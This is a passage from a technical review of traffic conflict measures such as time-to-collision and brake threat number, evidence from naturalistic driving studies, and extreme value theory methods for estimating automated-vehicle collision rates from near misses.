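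A small change in one car's position can leave two-dimensional TTC without a value. Suppose two cars, each 4 m long and 2 m wide, approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s. The front of the first car is 17 m from the 2-meter square where their paths cross, so its rear leaves the square after 2.3 seconds. If the front of the second car is 22 m from the square, it arrives after 2.2 seconds, and the TTC is 2.2 seconds. If it is 24 m from the square, it arrives after 2.4 seconds, and the TTC has no value, even though the second car enters the square only 0.1 seconds after the first leaves.

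Borsos and colleagues compared TTC with T2, an indicator that avoids this break. T2 is the expected time until the second road user reaches the crossing point, whether or not the two would collide, so in the example it moves smoothly from 2.2 to 2.4 seconds. They used two days of video from an intersection in Minsk, with 792 encounters between a car turning left and an oncoming car. T2 was defined for all 792 encounters, but TTC was defined for only 194.

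PET is measured after any evasive action, so a driver who brakes to a stop at the last moment and lets the other car pass may record a PET of several seconds, as if nothing had happened. Salah and colleagues and *HERMES* also note that PET is known only once the encounter is over. It therefore can't be used for warnings, but this doesn't affect its use in extrapolation.

The same value can also mean different things in different settings. Jiao and colleagues give the example of a 3-second TTC, which could be dangerous on a highway but not for cars slowing toward a city intersection. A PET of 2 seconds may be risky for crossing cars but is common among cyclists. A car creeping toward a queue 1 m away at 1 m/s has a TTC of only 1 second, but its BTN is 0.06. BTN also reflects the road surface, if someone measures it. On ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, the first scene above has a BTN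 of 1.25, while its TTC is still 2 seconds.

BTN comes closest to meeting the requirements, and Åsljung's field data also favor it over TTC. But both measures miss the risk of following closely when the follower is no faster than the leader. If two cars travel at 30 m/s with a 5 m gap, BTN is zero and TTC is infinite. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) found that the follower was no faster than the leader in 51% of 745,540 car-following frames from drone recordings of an expressway in Nanjing. Laughter calculated that the cars would have collided in 7.6% of those frames if the leader had braked at 6 m/s² and the follower had braked equally hard after one second.

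That figure describes how exposed drivers are to a sudden stop, but calculating a collision rate would also require knowing how often such stops happen. If the lead vehicle brakes, BTN rises within a second or so, and the encounter is recorded as a near miss. The blind spot is therefore more serious for a warning system than for an extrapolation based on enough driving data.

### The premise that collisions lie on the same continuum

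Let X be the highest value of a measure such as BTN in one encounter, let c be the measure's value at a collision, and let N be the number of encounters per year. The expected number of collisions per year is N·P(X ≥ c). Extrapolation estimates P(X ≥ c) from how often X exceeds lower values, assuming that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape up to c.

A good argument supports the assumption. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that a near-crash easily becomes a crash if the vehicle ahead behaves the same way but the following driver reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. Reaction times and braking vary continuously, so outcomes should too. Jiao and colleagues also observe that, under the 1977 definition, every collision was a conflict until it became unavoidable.

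But this last point only describes a single event. A car that hits a wall passes through every value of TTC down to zero, yet other drivers with the same problem do not necessarily have near misses at each of those values. A driver who falls asleep while approaching a stationary truck will usually either hit it or wake in time to stop comfortably. Such a cause can produce many collisions and hardly any near misses.

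Near misses also select for people who avoided the collision, partly because many studies find near misses by searching for hard braking or swerving. Such a search leaves out encounters in which nobody reacted and the vehicles missed each other by luck. A measure of distance and speed, such as TTC, would catch these encounters, but only if the analyst applies it to all of the driving and not just to the moments with hard braking.

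Automatic braking can make the causes of collisions differ from those of near misses. Early systems used the time to collision (TTC) and the driver's own braking to decide when to act, according to *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe, 2022). If a system brakes at 8 m/s² whenever the TTC falls to 1 second, and we ignore delays in the brakes, it prevents every collision with a detected vehicle at closing speeds up to 2 × 8 × 1 = 16 m/s. Below that speed, the remaining collisions involve objects that the system did not detect, or brakes that failed. Near misses with detected vehicles, however numerous, don't measure how often the sensors miss an object.

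The car's own records may not contain near misses with undetected objects, because software cannot compute a TTC to something it has not registered. Åsljung mentions a camera system that fails to classify a kind of object absent from its training data. If the car passes half a meter from such an object, its log does not record the object. Only a second set of sensors or a person reviewing the video could find the event.

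### A mixture of late braking and inattention

Suppose a fleet's encounters go wrong in two ways. Late braking causes 10,000 near misses and 1 collision a year, while inattention causes 10 near misses and 4 collisions. If an analyst pools the data, 99.9% of the near misses come from late braking, so the fitted curve will reflect that group's rate of one collision per 10,000 near misses. It will predict about 1 collision a year, when the true number is 5.

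The pooled count of near misses would also be a misleading measure of improvement. Better brakes that halved both the near misses and the collisions from late braking would cut total near misses by half, but would reduce collisions only from 5 to 4.5. A system that eliminated inattention would prevent 80% of the collisions but reduce near misses by only 0.1%.

Whether the data give any warning depends on how the inattentive near misses spread over the scale. Let closeness run from 0 for the mildest near miss to 1 for contact, and suppose that within each group the number of events falls by a constant factor for each step along this scale. The expected number of events per year at or beyond each level is then:

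| Closeness | Late braking | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,001 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1 (collision) | 1 | 4 |

Inattention accounts for about a third of the events beyond 0.75. A curve fitted only to those events would predict more than one collision, but there are only about ten of them a year. If inattention produced no near misses, no threshold would reveal it.

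### Evidence from naturalistic driving studies

Studies that record volunteers' everyday driving can compare crashes with near-crashes directly. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) did so with the 100-Car data in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. They defined a crash as any contact that measurably transferred energy, and a near-crash as any situation that required anyone involved to make a rapid evasive maneuver. They proposed that near-crashes can stand in for crashes if the two have the same or similar causes and their frequencies rise and fall together. Since they could not test causes directly, they compared how often contributing factors such as drowsiness or an icy road were present in crashes and near-crashes.

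Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors and near-crashes had 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, however, crashes had significantly more factors than near-crashes (2.93 versus 2.27). Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes.

Crashes and near-crashes differed most in the drivers' reactions. The driver reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues conclude that whether the driver reacts often determines whether an event becomes a crash. They do not regard this as an obstacle to using near-crashes to identify risk factors, which was their aim, because they do not count the driver's reaction as a risk factor.

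Differences in cause between crashes and near misses make it harder to estimate a collision rate. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as a sign of crash risk, notes that the validity of a surrogate depends on what one wants to learn from it. If crashes in which the driver did not react had no counterpart among the near misses, and the extrapolation were perfect for all other crashes, it would underestimate the rate in the 100-Car data by a factor of 1.5 for all crashes and 2.8 for those with a vehicle ahead. The actual underestimate is probably smaller, since the driver also did not react in 37 near-crashes.

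Knipling (2015), in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, makes the strongest case against using near misses as a stand-in for crashes. Guo and colleagues had found that crash and near-crash counts were almost perfectly correlated across weather and lighting conditions, with R² values of 0.97 and above, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Knipling calls this the easiest validation test imaginable, because both kinds of event came from the same dataset. Most driving also happens in clear weather, so the two counts would probably match even if the events had different causes. Knipling reports an R² of only 0.19 when the counts are compared across types of conflict.

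Guo and colleagues' counts for three of these types resemble the mixture example. There were about 25 near-crashes for each crash with a vehicle ahead, 6 for each crash with a following vehicle, and 2 for each single-vehicle crash. Applying the first ratio to single-vehicle near-crashes would underestimate the number of single-vehicle crashes by a factor of about 12.

Knipling is mainly concerned with trucks. The truck made no avoidance maneuver in 1.5% of the events recorded in one truck study, but in 44% of the crashes in a federal study. Drivers were asleep in 1 of 915 recorded events but in 3.8% of the crashes. The recorded events were also most frequent in heavy traffic, whereas fatal crashes caused by fatigue peak in the early morning. These differences may be partly because the crashes in the federal study were much more serious than the recorded events, but serious crashes matter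 most for deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, used extreme value statistics to look for selection bias in the 100-Car data. Among events in which the volunteer's car struck or nearly struck the car ahead, they found a severe discrepancy between crashes and near-crashes. They concluded that these crashes had little relevance for traffic safety. Since any contact counted as a crash, many may have been light bumps at low speed. By Knipling's count, only 12 of the 69 crashes in the 100-Car study caused injuries or led to a police report.

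SHRP 2, the largest study of this kind, followed 3,247 drivers over almost 80 million kilometers. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, a dozen search algorithms and a manual check of 5.5 million trips identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. That is fewer than 2 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study. Much of the difference must come from how each study searched for and defined events, so neither ratio can serve as a general rule for estimating crashes from near misses.

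The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) compared 46 rear-end crashes from SHRP 2 with 211 near-crashes. The two groups were similar in traffic density, type of area, number of lanes and position relative to intersections. They differed in other ways:

- The driver did not react at all in 17% of crashes, while 93% of near-crashes involved braking without locked wheels or braking combined with steering.
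- In crashes, the vehicle ahead had more often come to a stop before the driver reacted. In near-crashes it was more often still slowing down.
- Something blocked the driver's view in 30% of crashes and 17% of near-crashes.

The 17% is based on 46 crashes, so the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. The crashes and near-crashes were also found in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate differences in cause. A search for hard braking found almost all the near-crashes, while most of the crashes came from site reports and an automatic crash detector.

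*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) compares the characteristics of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, rated by hand for severity, with those of crashes at four levels of severity. It concludes that near-crashes are a practical substitute for crashes in models of high- and moderate-severity events, and leaves extreme crashes to future research.

These studies support extrapolating from near misses to crashes when the driver reacts too late or too weakly, but give little support for it when nobody reacts or no other vehicle is involved. Li and colleagues are more skeptical, because many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely and the correlation with crashes varies with the setting and the chosen threshold. They argue that surrogate measures can rank encounters by severity but cannot give an absolute risk.

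### Separating, combining and simulating near misses

The most direct way to handle a mixture is to divide the near misses by type, extrapolate each type separately and add up the rates. In the example, an analyst who could recognize inattention from video of the driver would fit the 10 near misses a year from inattention separately. But each type then has a smaller sample. At 10 events a year, it would take almost ten years to collect the 96 needed to estimate a frequency to within 20%, and the extrapolation adds further uncertainty.

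Collision types that have no near misses need a different kind of evidence. For collisions with undetected objects, a developer could multiply how often objects appear in the road by the probability that the sensors miss one. If there is debris in the lane every 10,000 miles and the sensors miss it once in a thousand times, the car will hit debris about once in 10 million miles. Both factors are far easier to measure than the collision rate itself, although measuring the probability of a miss requires an independent record of what was on the road.

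Knipling proposes weighting near misses by type of location, type of event and time of day, so that their mix matches that of serious crashes. This suits research on the causes of human crashes, but not a new automated system, which has no crash record to match and may fail in ways that human drivers do not.

When one measure does not fit all encounters, an analyst might use several, such as BTN for vehicles ahead and T2 or PET for crossing paths. Jiao and colleagues learn from data how close road users normally come in a given context, then score an encounter by how rarely people come that close in similar circumstances. They trained their method on lane changes on German highways and tested it on near-crashes from the 100-Car study, where it gave effective warnings for a broad range of conflicts.

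De Gelder and colleagues replace closeness with the probability of a crash in the next few seconds:

P(C | x) = ∫ P(C | x, y) p(y | x) dy.

Here C is a crash, x is the present situation and y is what the surrounding traffic does next. p(y | x) is learned from recorded traffic, and P(C | x, y) is found by simulating the driver or the automated system. A given crash probability means the same thing in every situation, which isn't quite true of any measure in the table above. But p(y | x) is a behavior model, so any errors in its tail carry over into the crash probability.

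A more targeted simulation takes a real near miss, removes the evasive action and computes what would have happened. Olleja and colleagues did this with near-crashes from SHRP 2 and with ordinary driving from the highD drone recordings. They assumed that the following driver was asleep and compared the resulting crashes with reconstructions of real rear-end crashes on German highways. The crashes generated from near-crashes had similar TTC values before impact to the real crashes but substantially different impact speeds. Cases in which a fast car catches up with a slow one from a distance were also far rarer in both sources than in the real crashes.

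That gap probably arises because a driver who sees a slow vehicle far ahead normally brakes in time, so no near miss occurs. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* avoids part of the problem by adding near-crashes only as variations of the recorded crashes they resemble. It adjusts the weights to preserve the original distributions, so the near-crashes add variety while the crashes still determine how common each kind of event is.

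Estimating a collision rate from such simulations also requires the probability that the evasive action does not happen. Suppose 1,000 of the late-braking near misses in the mixture example would have ended in a collision if the driver had been looking away for two seconds. If drivers look away that long in 0.4% of such situations, the expected number of collisions is 4 a year, the number that the pooled extrapolation missed. The 0.4% has to come from recordings of drivers' eyes in the same kind of situation, because drivers may be more or less likely to look away when the vehicle ahead is braking. For an automated car, the corresponding figure is how often its sensors lose track of a vehicle when the car needs to brake.

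## Extreme value theory: from near misses to a collision rate

Traffic engineers have often converted near misses into expected collisions with a fixed ratio taken from crash records. Extreme value theory (EVT) estimates the chance of a collision from the near misses alone, based on how quickly encounters become rarer as the time-to-collision (TTC) shrinks. If they become only slightly rarer from 1.5 seconds to 1 and then to 0.5, a fair number should reach zero, which is a collision, but few or none should if they become rarer quickly. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Lima Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) lists needing neither a fixed ratio nor crash data as an advantage of EVT. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of EVT in road safety back to 1996.

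### Two limit theorems

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent values from the same distribution, and let Mₙ be the largest of them. Suppose that for some constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ, the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit is not concentrated on a single point. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which dates from 1928 and 1943, the limit must then have the form

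G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the square bracket is positive. This is the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), with location μ, scale σ and shape parameter ξ. The theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages: the details of the original distribution drop out, and only a few parameters remain to be estimated.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, concerns all values above a threshold u. As u rises toward the upper limit of X, the amounts by which values exceed it approach a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

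P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0,

where σ depends on the threshold. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, note that exceedances have this limit if and only if maxima have the GEV limit, and that ξ is the same in both.

The sign of ξ decides the type of tail:

- If ξ > 0, the tail is heavy and falls like a power of y. Student's t distribution is an example.
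- If ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. The Gaussian belongs here.
- If ξ < 0, the tail ends at a finite limit, σ/|ξ| above the threshold. A uniform distribution has ξ = −1.

Both theorems assume independent values from one distribution, but versions exist for data in which neighboring values are related, as long as conditions stay the same over time. The approximation also needs a high enough threshold or, for maxima, large enough blocks of data.

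The GEV leads to the block maxima method, in which the analyst divides the data into equal blocks and keeps the largest value from each. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) uses one cycle of the traffic signal as a block. Small blocks approximate the limit poorly, and large ones leave few maxima to fit. Åsljung adds that the method wastes data when several of the worst events fall in the same block. He prefers the peaks-over-threshold method, which fits the GPD to every event beyond a threshold. Yue and colleagues cite studies that found peaks-over-threshold more accurate for traffic conflicts. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near-misses to real-time COR*, prefer block maxima for predicting risk in real time, partly because the results depend less on a threshold.

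The choice of method can change the estimate a good deal. In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues applied both methods to four hours of video from a crosswalk in Athens. Block maxima gave a crash risk of 0.069, and peaks over threshold gave 0.021.

### From near misses to collisions per year

Suppose an automated car drives around the clock, 8,760 hours a year, and its TTC to another vehicle falls below 1.5 seconds about twice an hour. After 100 hours, its log holds 200 near misses.

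1. Negate the TTC. EVT describes large values, but danger lies at small ones, so the analyst works with X = −TTC. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does this and counts a TTC of zero or less as a crash. The brake threat number (BTN) already grows with danger and needs no change of sign.
2. Keep one value per encounter, the smallest TTC it reached.
3. Choose a threshold, here a TTC of 1.5 seconds. The excess of each near miss is y = 1.5 − TTC.
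4. Fit the GPD to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. Suppose this gives σ = 0.40 seconds and ξ = −0.2.
5. Evaluate the fitted curve at contact, where y = 1.5. The probability that a near miss goes all the way is (1 − 0.2 × 1.5/0.40)⁵ = 0.25⁵, or about 0.00098.
6. Multiply by the rate of near misses: 2 × 8,760 × 0.00098 is about 17 collisions a year.
7. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both σ and ξ.

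The second step helps keep the events independent, as the analysis assumes. An analyst who counted ten readings of each near miss as separate events would report a standard error about a third of the correct size. Separate encounters can also be related, for example when pedestrians cross in a group, so Kalantari and colleagues thin out clusters of events before fitting (declustering).

Any collisions in the data need separate treatment because they all have a TTC of exactly zero, and a continuous curve gives no probability to any single value. Cavadas and colleagues therefore leave them out of the fit. The fitted curve may extend past zero to negative TTCs, which have no physical meaning, and the analyst counts the probability of a negative TTC as the probability of a collision.

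The result depends heavily on ξ. With σ fixed at 0.40, the same near misses give these collision rates:

| ξ | Largest possible excess | Probability that a near miss becomes a collision | Collisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.024 | 412 |
| −0.1 | 4.0 s | 0.0091 | 159 |
| −0.2 | 2.0 s | 0.00098 | 17 |
| −0.25 | 1.6 s | 0.000015 | 0.27 |
| −0.27 | 1.48 s | 0 | 0 |

A human driver who crashes once every 12,000 hours would crash about 0.7 times in the same 8,760 hours. The automated car would look worse than the human driver at ξ = −0.24, with 1.2 collisions a year, and better at ξ = −0.25.

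### How precisely the data determine the shape

For ξ above −0.5, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. With 200 near misses and ξ = −0.2, the standard error is about 0.06, which is too large to distinguish −0.2 from −0.25. Cavadas and colleagues report a similar standard error of 0.05 for their estimate of ξ = −0.236. They fitted a GEV to 463 passing maneuvers with a TTC below 1.5 seconds in a driving simulator.

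The table overstates the resulting spread in the collision rate because it changes ξ while holding σ fixed. Both are estimated from the same data, and a sample that makes ξ too low usually makes σ too high, which restores some of the probability that the lower ξ removes. The covariances that Drees and colleagues give for a fixed threshold imply a correlation of about −0.8 between the two estimates in this example.

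If ξ moves by one standard error in either direction and σ stays at 0.40, the rate ranges from 0.05 to 81 collisions a year. If σ moves with ξ as it typically would, the range is 2.3 to 42, which is still a factor of 18.

The 95% interval for the collision rate is wider, running from zero to about 100 a year under the same normal approximation for σ and ξ. The tail ends exactly at contact when σ + 1.5ξ is zero, and before contact when it is negative. In the example, σ + 1.5ξ is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.06, so its 95% interval includes values at which no collision is possible. With an interval this wide for the collision rate, 100 hours of driving is too little to determine whether this car is safer than a human driver.

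Estimating the collision rate to within a factor of two, at 95% confidence, would take about 3,500 near misses, or 1,700 hours, by extrapolation. Counting collisions directly would take eight collisions, or about 4,100 hours. The difference is larger for a safer car. With ξ = −0.25 and 0.27 collisions a year, extrapolation would take about 37,000 hours and counting about 262,000. These figures assume that the GPD is exactly right all the way to contact.

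The normal approximation can be poor in small samples, and the uncertainty is usually lopsided, so analysts often use a profile likelihood interval instead. For each possible collision rate, they find the σ and ξ that best fit the data while producing that rate, then keep the rates whose fit is not much worse than the best overall. Åsljung also used the uncertainty of the extrapolation in a monitor that stops a fleet already on the road when its near misses indicate too high a collision rate. In a simulated field test, monitoring near misses exposed people to much less risk than waiting for collisions to accumulate.

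### When the fitted tail ends before a collision

When ξ is negative, the largest possible excess is σ/|ξ|. A collision requires an excess of 1.5 seconds, so with σ = 0.40 the estimated collision rate is exactly zero when ξ is below −0.267. At ξ = −0.27, the tail ends at 1.48 seconds, so the minimum possible TTC under the fitted curve is 0.02 seconds.

Kalantari and colleagues call a finite limit physically plausible, since geometry and the laws of motion constrain how vehicles and pedestrians meet. But no physical law stops the TTC just short of zero, and cars do collide. If the estimated collision rate is zero, the analyst should therefore report the upper end of the confidence interval rather than treat the estimate as evidence that the car is safe.

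A more negative ξ also causes trouble for maximum likelihood itself. The usual theory assumes that the range of possible values does not depend on the parameters being estimated, but here the endpoint σ/|ξ| does. How much this matters depends on how the density behaves near the endpoint, where it is proportional to

(1 − |ξ|y/σ)^(1/|ξ| − 1).

At ξ = −0.2 the exponent is 4, and the density fades smoothly to zero. Few observations lie near the endpoint, and the usual theory still holds. At ξ = −0.5 the exponent is 1, so the density falls linearly to zero. As ξ decreases further, the density drops more abruptly, and the endpoint estimate depends increasingly on the largest observations alone.

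The limit of −0.5 comes from the standard error, which depends on the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. Near the endpoint, this slope grows like 1/(1 − |ξ|y/σ). If U is the probability of exceeding y, then 1 − |ξ|y/σ = U^|ξ|, and U is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of the squared term is therefore the average of U^(−2|ξ|), which is infinite once |ξ| reaches 0.5, so the formula for the standard error no longer applies. For ξ between −1 and −0.5, *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2016) cites earlier results suggesting that the errors are not Gaussian and shrink at a rate that depends on ξ, which would make ordinary confidence intervals wrong.

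When ξ is below −1, the exponent is negative and the density rises to infinity at the endpoint. If the endpoint equals the largest observation, the likelihood is infinite however badly the curve fits the rest of the data. *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) cites the standard result, from 1985, that maximum likelihood estimates are unlikely to be obtainable when the true ξ is in this range. The likelihood has this infinite peak for every sample, even when the true ξ is −0.2, so a program that searches all values of ξ can move toward the peak. Drees and colleagues avoid this by searching only above −0.5.

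### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary encounters that the limit theorem does not describe, and the extrapolation is biased. If it is too high, few near misses remain. Two common plots help with the choice, and both use the fact that the exceedances of a GPD over a higher threshold again follow a GPD. The shape ξ stays the same, and the scale changes from σ_u at threshold u to

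σ_v = σ_u + ξ(v − u)

at a higher threshold v.

In the example, suppose the analyst moves the threshold from a TTC of 1.5 seconds to 1.0. The scale becomes 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30 seconds, and the rate of near misses falls from 2 to 0.47 an hour. The probability that one of these near misses becomes a collision is (1 − 0.2 × 1.0/0.30)⁵, or about 0.0041. Multiplying by 0.47 × 8,760 again gives 17 collisions a year. If the GPD holds above the lower threshold, the higher one should give the same answer apart from sampling error.

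A parameter stability plot shows the estimates of ξ, and of the adjusted scale σ_v − ξv, for a series of thresholds. The analyst picks the lowest threshold above which both stay roughly constant. A mean residual life plot shows the average excess over each threshold, which for a GPD with ξ < 1 is

e(v) = [σ_u + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ).

This is a straight line in v. In the example, the average excess is 0.33 seconds at a TTC threshold of 1.5 and 0.25 seconds at 1.0. The analyst looks for the point beyond which the plot is straight.

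Both plots are hard to read because the estimates become more uncertain where the approximation should be best. Only about 47 of the 200 near misses have a TTC below 1.0 second. At that threshold the standard error of ξ is about 0.12, so any estimate between −0.43 and 0.03 would be compatible with −0.2. Kalantari and colleagues compared 12 thresholds for their crosswalk and chose a TTC of 1.013 seconds, which left 54 of 2,348 observations. They describe this threshold as lying within a transitional region of the tail.

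In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and try them on summer rainfall in Padua. Judged by eye, the mean residual life plot seems to settle toward 50 millimeters a day, but an automated version of the same method picks the lowest candidate, 13.58 millimeters. Another procedure, which assumes a heavy tail, returns 47.6 millimeters in one version and a higher value in another. Exceedances fall from 663 at the lowest candidate to 17 at the highest. Even so, the maximum likelihood estimates of the rainfall expected once in a century hardly change with the threshold, although ξ does. Errors in σ and ξ partly cancel here too. Collision estimates are less likely to be this stable when the fitted tail ends close to the point of contact, as it does in the example.

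Some analysts take a fixed share of the most extreme data. Yue and colleagues mention rules that use the top 5%, 10% or 12%. Belzile and Davison call a fixed share inappropriate, because the theory requires the share to shrink as the sample grows. They also suggest a practical minimum of about 20 exceedances.

#### Automatic methods

Automatic methods remove the analyst's judgment from the choice of threshold. Confidence intervals are usually calculated as if the threshold were known in advance, but some automatic methods also account for the uncertainty in choosing it. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, choose the threshold by balancing bias against variance and include the uncertainty of that choice in their estimates of extreme values. Åsljung tested three automatic methods on field data from human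 drivers. All three chose plausible thresholds for both measures tested, but the conclusions about collisions still differed with the threshold.

Yue and colleagues estimate the threshold along with the model's other parameters. Their model covers all conflicts, with an ordinary distribution on the safe side of the threshold and a GPD on the dangerous side. They tried five distributions for the safe side on data from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, and the lognormal worked best. The method uses all the data, but mild conflicts can then have too much influence on the tail, a problem Belzile and Davison warn about in models of this kind. If the lognormal fits mild conflicts badly, the threshold may shift to compensate.

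### Negated or reciprocal TTC

An analyst can also take the reciprocal, 1/TTC, which turns small TTCs into large values. Both scales rank the encounters in the same order but lead to different extrapolations.

Suppose the fitted GPD for negated TTC again has ξ = −0.2 and σ = 0.40. Of 200 near misses, about 47 then have a TTC below 1.0 second and 6 have one below 0.5 seconds. A GPD for 1/TTC that matches both counts has ξ = 0.43, which is a heavy tail. At every TTC from 1.5 seconds to zero, the two curves differ by fewer than two near misses out of 200, so no plot or test could tell them apart with that much data.

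On the reciprocal scale, contact is at infinity. Every GPD assigns infinity a probability of zero, so the analyst has to define a collision as a TTC below some small cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.1 seconds, the reciprocal curve gives about 10 collisions a year, while the negated curve puts 43 encounters a year below the same cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01 seconds, the reciprocal curve gives 0.04 collisions a year. Its estimate therefore depends mainly on a cutoff that the data do not determine.

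Published values of ξ are comparable only if they were estimated on the same scale. Kalantari and colleagues fitted their model on an inverse scale of TTC and found ξ = 0.33, whereas Cavadas and colleagues used negated TTC and found ξ = −0.236. One study is about pedestrians and the other about passing cars, but the difference in scale alone could produce opposite signs.

Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, found the same problem in wave heights from the North Sea. They analyzed the height itself and then its square, which is proportional to the drag force on a structure. ξ was −0.12 for the height, which implies an upper limit, and 0.11 for the square, which implies none. The estimated once-in-a-century wave height was 14.66 meters when they analyzed the height and 16.27 meters when they analyzed its square.

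They estimate the scale along with the tail. They raise the measurements to a power λ and use the data to estimate λ, so the final interval includes the uncertainty about the scale. This method requires positive values, so it does not work directly on negated TTC. For traffic, the reasons for choosing a particular scale have to come mostly from outside the data. Negated TTC is zero at contact, and BTN is 1 when braking can no longer prevent a collision. These finite limits make both measures easier to extrapolate than 1/TTC, which has no finite value at contact.

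### What the theorems do not guarantee

The theorems guarantee a limiting form if a limit exists. One exists for most textbook distributions, but Wadsworth and colleagues mention a distribution whose tail probability, 1/log x, falls too slowly for either theorem to apply. This exception hardly matters for braking or TTC. A more practical difficulty is that an analyst cannot use the theorems to determine whether a given threshold is close enough to the limit.

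The Gaussian shows how slowly ξ can approach its limit. That limit is 0, but Belzile and Davison note that in practice a fit to Gaussian data gives a negative ξ. Their formula for the ξ that best describes the tail above a finite threshold gives −0.16 at two standard deviations, −0.09 at three and −0.04 at five. A tail fitted with the parameters for two standard deviations would end at about 4.7 standard deviations. A real Gaussian exceeds that about once in 700,000 draws, so the extrapolation would wrongly assign those values zero probability.

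Even when the GPD is close to the true distribution of exceedances in the theorem's sense, its estimate of a small probability may be far off. Drees and colleagues state the result in terms of the largest absolute difference between the two distributions, which shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the difference is at most 0.01 everywhere, which would be an excellent fit. The estimated probability that a near miss becomes a collision was 0.00098 in the example, so the true value could be anything from zero to about 0.011, or up to roughly 190 collisions a year. Some functions describe how fast a distribution approaches its limit, but Belzile and Davison consider them too hard to estimate to be useful in data analysis.

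The theorems also don't cover a change in the process between the threshold and the collision. In the example, most near misses have a TTC above 1 second. If the car's emergency brake acts only below 0.8 seconds, the fitted curve mostly describes driving without the brake, so the extrapolation misses much of its effect.

### Changing conditions, several sites and more than one measure

Real near misses come from different distributions because driving conditions vary. Traffic may be denser in the afternoon, and braking takes longer in the rain. Suppose that ξ is −0.2 throughout, but σ is 0.30 in half of the near misses and 0.50 in the other half. The first half produces no collisions and the second produces about 90 a year. An analyst who used the average σ of 0.40 for all the near misses would estimate 17 collisions a year.

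Models with covariates address this by letting the parameters depend on measured conditions. For a condition x such as traffic volume, the scale might be

log σ = β₀ + β₁x,

where the logarithm keeps σ positive. The analyst estimates β₀ and β₁, calculates the collision rate for each value of x, and averages over the conditions in which the car will drive. Yue and colleagues let the threshold vary in the same way but keep ξ free of covariates, because ξ is already hard to estimate as a single number.

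In the simulator study by Cavadas and colleagues, 100 drivers completed 1,287 passing maneuvers on a two-lane road. The risk of a head-on collision depended on the gap in oncoming traffic, how closely the driver had followed the car ahead before passing, that car's speed and the road's curvature. Adding the driver's gender improved the model further. But covariates like these can correct only for conditions that someone has measured, and distraction often isn't measured.

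Bayesian hierarchical models address small samples by pooling data from several sites. Each site has its own parameters, but the model assumes that these vary around a common average, and it estimates the average and the variation together. The estimates for sites with little data then rely more on data from the others. Suppose one site has 50 near misses and an estimated ξ of −0.35, while the average over all sites is −0.2 and true values typically differ from it by 0.05. The standard error at this site is about 0.11, so its own data get a weight of about 16%, and the pooled estimate is −0.22. With σ = 0.40 and two near misses an hour, pooling changes the estimated collision rate from zero to about 5 a year.

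Anis and colleagues pooled data from 28 locations along one boulevard in Miami, collected by the sensors of automated cars. Letting the effects of covariates differ between groups of locations improved a standard measure of fit by up to 7.5% over a model with the same effects everywhere. Salah and colleagues describe related work by the same group on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

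Pooling helps only if the sites are similar. A developer could pool successive releases of a car's software in the same way, since each release starts with few near misses of its own, but this would pull the estimate for a new release toward those of its predecessors. That could hide a new fault until the new release had accumulated enough driving to outweigh the earlier data.

Bivariate models address encounters that can end in more than one kind of collision. A driver who passes another car may hit an oncoming vehicle or cut in too close to the car just passed. Cavadas and colleagues measured the TTC to the oncoming vehicle and the time gap to the passed one. They fitted an extreme value distribution to each and joined the two with a copula, a function that describes how two variables depend on each other. If F and G are the two separate distributions and C is the copula, the joint distribution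 is

L(x, y) = C{F(x), G(y)}.

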